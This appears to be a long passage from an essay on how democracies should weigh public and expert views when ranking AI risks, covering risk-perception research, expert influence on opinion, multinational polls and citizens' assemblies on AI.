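Sunstein thought that a democracy should act on people's values but not on their factual mistakes, and that expert agencies should catch the mistakes by comparing costs and benefits. An official who followed this advice would want to know how many deaths chatbots cause and prevent, and what a new law would change, before making suicides linked to chatbots the first priority.

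The argument does not clearly favour the experts who warn of extinction, though. Extinction is also a vivid outcome, and a sceptic could say that the signers of the 2023 statement were neglecting its probability. On the other hand, Sunstein proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle", under which governments may reasonably take precautions against the worst outcomes when nobody can give them reliable probabilities, as long as they also count what the precautions cost. Experts' estimates of catastrophic AI risk differ by a factor of ten or more, so an agency that wanted to correct the public's estimate would first have to choose which experts to believe.

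### What the public's fears may express

The psychologist Paul Slovic had already offered a different explanation of why the public and experts disagree. His *Perception of Risk* (1987) described a study in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and a group of college students ranked nuclear power first, while a group of risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them 22nd.

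The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused per year. Laypeople also considered other factors, and worried more about a hazard if those exposed had not chosen it, if its risks fell unfairly on some people, if they dreaded it, or if it could kill many at once or threaten future generations. Slovic concluded that the public's idea of risk was richer than the experts' and included legitimate concerns that technical assessments usually left out.

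Dan Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues made this criticism of Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), arguing that people's fears partly express their idea of a good society. Someone who fears handguns and someone who fears being disarmed may both be defending a way of life. An agency that dismisses either fear as a mistake, they argued, overrides that person's values while claiming only to correct a factual error. Sunstein replied in *Misfearing* (2006) that cultural outlooks can also lead people into factual mistakes, and that a democracy need not act on those mistakes.

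Some evidence suggests that values shape views of AI. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 3,524 US adults in spring 2021, along with 425 master's students who had just finished a graduate course in AI. Attitudes varied with how much people valued equality and individual freedom, how far they avoided risk in general and how much they distrusted technology. People who expected to benefit from AI were more willing to see it used, but expecting a benefit did not affect how much regulation they wanted. The students supported using AI more than the public did, but did not support regulating it more. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues warn that limiting the debate to the most knowledgeable could sideline the people who see the most risk. However, their "experts" were students, and they ran the survey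 before ChatGPT was released.

The AI debate partly reverses the roles that experts and the public played in the nuclear debate. Slovic's findings suggest that the public would dread extinction by AI, since it would be involuntary, unfamiliar and total. Yet people rank it low when they have to choose, while some of the people who build AI dread a disaster with no death toll to count. Both the public's complaint about jobs and the experts' complaint about extinction can appeal to consent, because nobody asked office workers whether they wanted to compete with AI or humanity whether it wanted to run a 5% risk of extinction.

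### Dividing the work between citizens and experts

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Christiano proposes a division of labour in which citizens choose society's aims and how to trade them off against one another, while politicians, officials and experts work out the means. In *Rational Deliberation among Experts and Citizens* (2012), he adds that citizens can partly check experts they do not fully understand, because experts compete with one another and because people with overlapping knowledge can pass judgments along from experts to citizens.

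Ranking AI risks is hard to divide this way because it mixes aims and means. A simple way to write the value of a policy is

value = v × h × (p₀ − p₁)

where h is the size of the harm, p₀ is its probability without the policy, p₁ is its probability with the policy, and v is how much society cares about one unit of that harm. Experts can estimate h, p₀ and p₁. Choosing v is up to citizens.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing powerful models would cut the chance of a disaster killing a million people from 2% to 1%. On average, that prevents 10,000 deaths (1,000,000 × 0.01). For the same money, a retraining scheme would cut the chance that 500,000 people lose their livelihoods for good from 90% to 10%, which on average prevents 400,000 such losses. Testing comes first if citizens think a death is more than 40 times as bad as a lost livelihood.

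If a second group of experts thinks the first is ten times too alarmed, testing would prevent only 1,000 deaths by their estimate, and it would come first only if a death is more than 400 times as bad. Citizens who settle on 100 have done everything Christiano asks of them, but the ranking still depends on which experts are right. Voting cannot determine that. The ranking is not a purely technical matter for the experts either, because an official who has to act before they agree must decide how cautious to be, which is a question of values.

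Experts and the public can still divide some of the work. Panels like the one Saeri and colleagues assembled can supply a range of probabilities, and citizens can say how much risk they will accept. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* argues that randomly chosen citizens are well suited to judging what society values and how much risk it should bear, but should not ordinarily be expected to diagnose an urgent technical incident. Its example, the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, also shows how hard it is to keep the roles apart. The convention's members started from a long-term emissions target and worked on the means, proposing concrete policies to meet it.

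### When experts help to create the opinion they cite

Christiano's division also assumes that citizens' aims are their own. If experts persuade the public that extinction is the most urgent danger, and a government then cites public opinion as its reason for acting, the experts have in effect given themselves a mandate. This *circularity problem* weakens the mandate because public support is no longer an independent check on the experts.

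A poll taken only after a campaign of warnings cannot show whether the campaign created a majority or enlarged an existing one. Suppose that 60% of voters support a law after the campaign, and politicians quote that figure. If support was 55% beforehand, the campaign enlarged an existing majority, but if it was 45%, the campaign created the majority.

Kunievsky (2025), in *Polarization by Design*, takes the problem to its limit in a mathematical model. A ruling group gains a benefit H whenever it gets the policy it wants, but it needs the support of at least half the public. It can buy support, and the cost c(x) rises ever more steeply with the share x of the public that it has to win over. When the group has no later decisions to think about, it pays whenever the cost is smaller than the benefit, so the furthest it will move opinion is the distance Δ at which

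c(Δ) = H

If H = 4 and c(x) = 100x², then Δ is 0.2, and the group gives up on any policy with less than 30% support. If AI cuts the cost of persuasion to a quarter, c(x) becomes 25x², Δ rises to 0.4, and the group gives up only on policies with less than 10% support. Every policy the group enacts still has the support of half the public, but needing that support hardly restrains the group.

Kunievsky leaves open whether the ruling group is selfish or wants the best for everyone. When two rival groups take turns in power, each may try to push opinion so far to its side that the other cannot win it back, so competition does not guarantee that people stay open to persuasion. But the model assumes that spending money reliably changes opinion, and real warnings about AI have had small effects, as in the Zurich experiments. Effects that small could not have produced the large majority of Americans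 who support independent safety standards, though warnings repeated for years may have more effect than a warning read once.

Circularity is probably a bigger problem for beliefs about extinction than for the wish to regulate AI, because people can learn about scams and chatbots from experience but not about loss of control.

Pollsters can also have a stake in the policies they ask about. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) describes the organisation's mission as educating policymakers and the public about the need for oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence, and a sister organisation campaigns for such policies. In the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, respondents preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The institute attached a counterargument to the option of regulation, which is fairer than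 asking about regulation alone, but it wrote that counterargument itself. The result is more credible because pollsters with no such mission have also found large majorities for safety rules.

### A test for acceptable influence

The political theorist Lisa Disch argues in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation* (2011) that parties, campaigns and leaders usually help to form people's preferences, rather than just pass them on, by telling people what is at stake and which side they are on. If this is so, there is no public opinion free of elite influence to compare with the influenced one. Disch therefore denies that influence by itself invalidates a mandate. She judges the whole system by its *reflexivity*, meaning how far it lets people notice, question and reject the claims that others make on their behalf.

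A more practical test for a particular warning has three parts. People should be able to find out who is speaking, what the speaker stands to gain and what evidence the warning rests on. They should also have a real chance of hearing informed people who disagree. Finally, most of those persuaded should still agree after considering the speaker's interests and the opposing case. If a warning passes, it can contribute to a mandate even though it changed minds. A warning that fails may still be true, but governments then need another justification for acting on it.

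#### Company heads who warn about their own products

The best argument for AI executives who warn about their own technology is that they have a duty to speak. The owner of a chemical plant who knew it might explode would be wrong to keep quiet to protect sales, and the same applies to them. Their warnings can be true even when they benefit the company. Their critics' best argument is that executives often propose a remedy along with the warning, and the remedy may also benefit the company. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion, but all the revenue of one that earns $10 million. The rule might protect the public and also remove the large company's future competitors.

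Warnings from company heads do only moderately well on the test. It is public knowledge whom these executives work for, but outsiders often cannot inspect the test results behind their warnings. Critics can answer, as they did in 2023, though American readers mostly hear from people in the industry. We don't know whether the opinions people form from these warnings survive reflection. People who distrust the companies are also less likely to be misled. In a 2025 Swiss survey, 10% of respondents had high trust in technology companies such as Google and OpenAI to develop AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities and research institutes.

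Governments should judge a company's warning separately from the remedy it proposes. They can treat the warning as a reason to investigate, have independent people check the evidence, and be most suspicious of remedies that place little burden on the company. A call for outside inspectors who can publish their findings is more convincing than a call for licences that only large firms could obtain.

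#### Campaigners who talk about jobs to prevent catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues, whose message test ranked jobs first and extinction last, want campaigners to start with harms that people already feel, then direct the resulting pressure towards rules that also cover catastrophe, such as audits and legal liability for developers. Their model is environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy security grew into a single lasting agenda. Their best argument is that technology companies' lobbying is likely to decide policy when the public is not paying attention, so organising people around real concerns about jobs and children would give voters a say that they otherwise lack. It is also normal in politics for members of a coalition to have different motives.

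The best argument against the strategy is that the two aims can diverge. An age limit for chatbots would disappoint Trippenbach and colleagues, but a parent who joined to protect a child might consider it a complete success. If campaigners then put the parent's support toward auditing frontier models, they are using it for something the parent did not ask for. The paper also suggests that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable of engaging with" the message about extinction. Someone who believes this has little reason to explain the campaign's other purpose to its supporters.

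The strategy is partly open because its advocates published it, but a parent who reads a leaflet about chatbots is unlikely to read the paper too. An experiment could test whether supporters would change their minds if they knew the organisers' motives. Researchers would recruit people who back an audit law because of concerns about jobs or children, tell a random half that its organisers mainly hope to prevent extinction, and then ask everyone again whether they support the law. If the informed half's support held steady, the difference in motives would hardly matter.

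### Different reasons for the same rules

There is a good chance support would hold up, because many rules serve several purposes. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), Sunstein pointed out that people often agree on a particular decision while disagreeing about the principle behind it, and that this lets a divided society function. In July 2026, people in Engagious' focus groups backed the same safety rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The table gives examples of how far such agreement can reach.

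| Measure | What it does about present harms | What it does about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing before release | Finds bias and unsafe advice to children | Finds dangerous abilities |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Exposes harm to users | Exposes hidden test results |
| More money to fight cybercrime | Reduces scams and theft | Makes attacks on infrastructure harder |
| Tax on companies that cause lasting job losses | Pays for retraining | Very little |
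| Ban on training more powerful systems | May slow job losses | Directly limits the danger |

Experts and the public have little reason to disagree about the first three measures, but the last two involve a choice. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters preferred mandatory standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%.

Agreement on a testing law also leaves open what testers should look for, how long they may take and how the agency should divide its budget. Checking how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager may take only a few days, while looking for a hidden ability to help build a weapon could take months. People who agreed on the law for different reasons will disagree about whether to wait, so the conflict over priorities moves from parliament to the regulator, which fewer people watch.

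### What people in seven countries want from regulation

In the largest recent comparison of public preferences, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They asked about these choices more directly than most polls do, using a *conjoint experiment*, in which participants choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals about AI in the workplace, policing or war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology companies would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

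Proposals aimed at safety won 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time against 44%. This understates the preference, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim and the choice could reveal nothing about it. In the pairs where the aims differed, the safety proposal must have won about

0.5 + 0.06 / 0.57 = 0.605

or 60% of the time. That is a clear preference, but innovation still won two times in five.

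The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, and too weak in China to distinguish from chance. People also preferred governments to companies and international rules to national ones, but only about a quarter as strongly. Brazilians, however, slightly preferred companies to governments, Chinese people preferred national regulation, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that American policy, which stresses innovation and self-regulation, is the furthest from what the public wants, including the American public.

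They also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of the three. The preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker among the elite, and the preference for governments over companies was 8.6 points stronger. Most ministers, senior officials and company directors would belong to the elite group, so the people who write AI rules may care less about safety than the general public does.

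The elite group consisted of prosperous professionals of every kind, so this gap is not the same as the one between AI experts and the public. The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance, and the gap may partly reflect where the elite respondents lived. High incomes were much more common in the Indian and Chinese samples (48% and 35%) than in the German, British and American ones (about 13% each), and the preference for safety was weakest in India and China.

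The study supports cautious regulation but gives little guidance on priorities. "AI harms" could mean biased software or extinction, and respondents did not have to rank them. People who saw AI as riskier preferred safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made little difference. If seeing AI as risky causes people to prefer safety, experts who raise alarm also raise demand for safety rules, so the circularity problem applies to these figures too.

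### What citizens say after days of study

Organisers of public deliberation try to find out what people think once they have had time and information. In a *citizens' assembly*, also called a jury or panel, they choose a small group by lot to resemble the population, let it question experts over several days and ask it for recommendations. In a *deliberative poll*, a larger sample answers the same questions before and after discussion. DemocracyNext, which promotes these methods, counts more than 1,000 such assemblies and juries worldwide. Several recent ones have been about AI.

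The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) describes a panel of 60 Belgians in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU*. The members met over three weekends between February and April 2024. They first tried 15 AI applications, then chose their own themes and questioned speakers from universities, business and government. Before and after the panel, they rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5.

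| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust artificial intelligence | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI threatens employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |

The fall in worry about jobs is surprising, because the panel's report repeats an estimate that AI will change about 60% of jobs and eliminate 7%. The members may have come to think society could manage the change, since they asked for AI to "help people without replacing them". Their nine key messages also covered deepfakes, monopolies and human oversight, but none was about extinction. The organisers caution that the scores apply only to the people who took part, and there was no control group.

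Deliberation does not always calm people. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* heard mainly from one advocate and came away more worried about extinction. That audience chose to attend, while the Belgians were selected by lottery, so the two groups are not comparable. Still, opinions that hold up after one kind of deliberation may change after another, and whoever chooses the speakers has considerable influence over the result.

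EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a Swiss assembly and its survey of priorities for AI policy. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses in French-speaking Switzerland and received 734 replies. Asked to choose up to two priorities, respondents gave 36.4% of their choices to protecting privacy, 21.3% to preventing "uncontrolled or dangerous AI" and 9.1% to preventing unemployment and supporting workers. This is one of the few results in which a danger that includes loss of control ranks above jobs in a forced choice, though "dangerous AI" could also cover an unsafe medical device.

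The 40 people who then met for four days in November 2025 came up with a different list of five issues: the role of the state, access and education, the world of work, telling human creations from AI ones, and responsible practices. Loss of control was not among them, although the preamble asked for limits on AI's power to make decisions by itself. Jobs therefore became more prominent and uncontrolled AI less so, but the comparison is loose because survey respondents were given a list and the assembly wrote its own. Members also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end.

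The Swiss assembly illustrates the circularity problem on a small scale. The EPFL AI Center organised and partly funded it, and a professor from the center gave the main expert presentations. One of the assembly's 20 proposals was long-term funding for AI research, with EPFL as an example. Members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11, and they may well have made the same proposal without EPFL's involvement. Still, the proposal would have been more convincing from an assembly with a different host.

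Companies have sponsored deliberation too. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, found that some opinions about chatbots changed a great deal in a deliberative poll run with Meta, and that the views of chatbot users and non-users moved closer together. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on 503 people in the United States and India who discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, in November 2025. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies took part, and outside organisations checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants were comfortable with agents for low-risk tasks and wary of them in medicine and finance, but became more open to those uses if, for example, users had to approve each final action. The discussion was about how companies should develop and deploy agents, so it could not show whether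 participants would have preferred to slow the technology down.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* used a better design. It compared 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, who discussed AI rules in October 2025, with control groups of 273 and 67 people who did not take part. This separates the effect of deliberating from the effect of that month's news. The discussion was about a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people in areas such as work, housing and health care, so it again left out catastrophe.

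The main gap in this evidence is the panels' narrow agendas. A panel on health care, such as the 24-person Irish jury described in The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025), can recommend strong legislation on AI in hospitals but cannot say whether that should come before regulating dangerous models. To learn whether deliberation changes priorities, organisers would have to ask members to rank the same list of AI risks at the start and the end, and have a control group rank it at the same times. They would also have to call both witnesses who take the risk of human extinction seriously and witnesses who do not.

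Several proposals call for larger assemblies. Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that an Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national one in June 2026. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposes a global assembly, independent of companies and governments, to decide how fast the most advanced AI should develop. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) proposes a more modest one, in which 100 British citizens would study the risks of AI persuasion for 60 hours and the government would promise only to respond publicly.

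How much power a citizens' assembly should have depends on whether its members can speak for people who did not take part. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that they cannot simply do so, because other citizens have not heard the evidence that changed the members' minds. Asking those citizens to defer to the assembly is therefore much like asking them to defer to experts. An assembly can avoid this by feeding its arguments into public debate, but that requires media coverage, and DemocracyNext acknowledges that assemblies are slow, expensive and hard to scale up. The Belgian panel complained that the country's media had shown little interest in its work. Its 57 members came to trust AI more over three weekends, but most of the other 11 million or so Belgians had no reason to change their minds.
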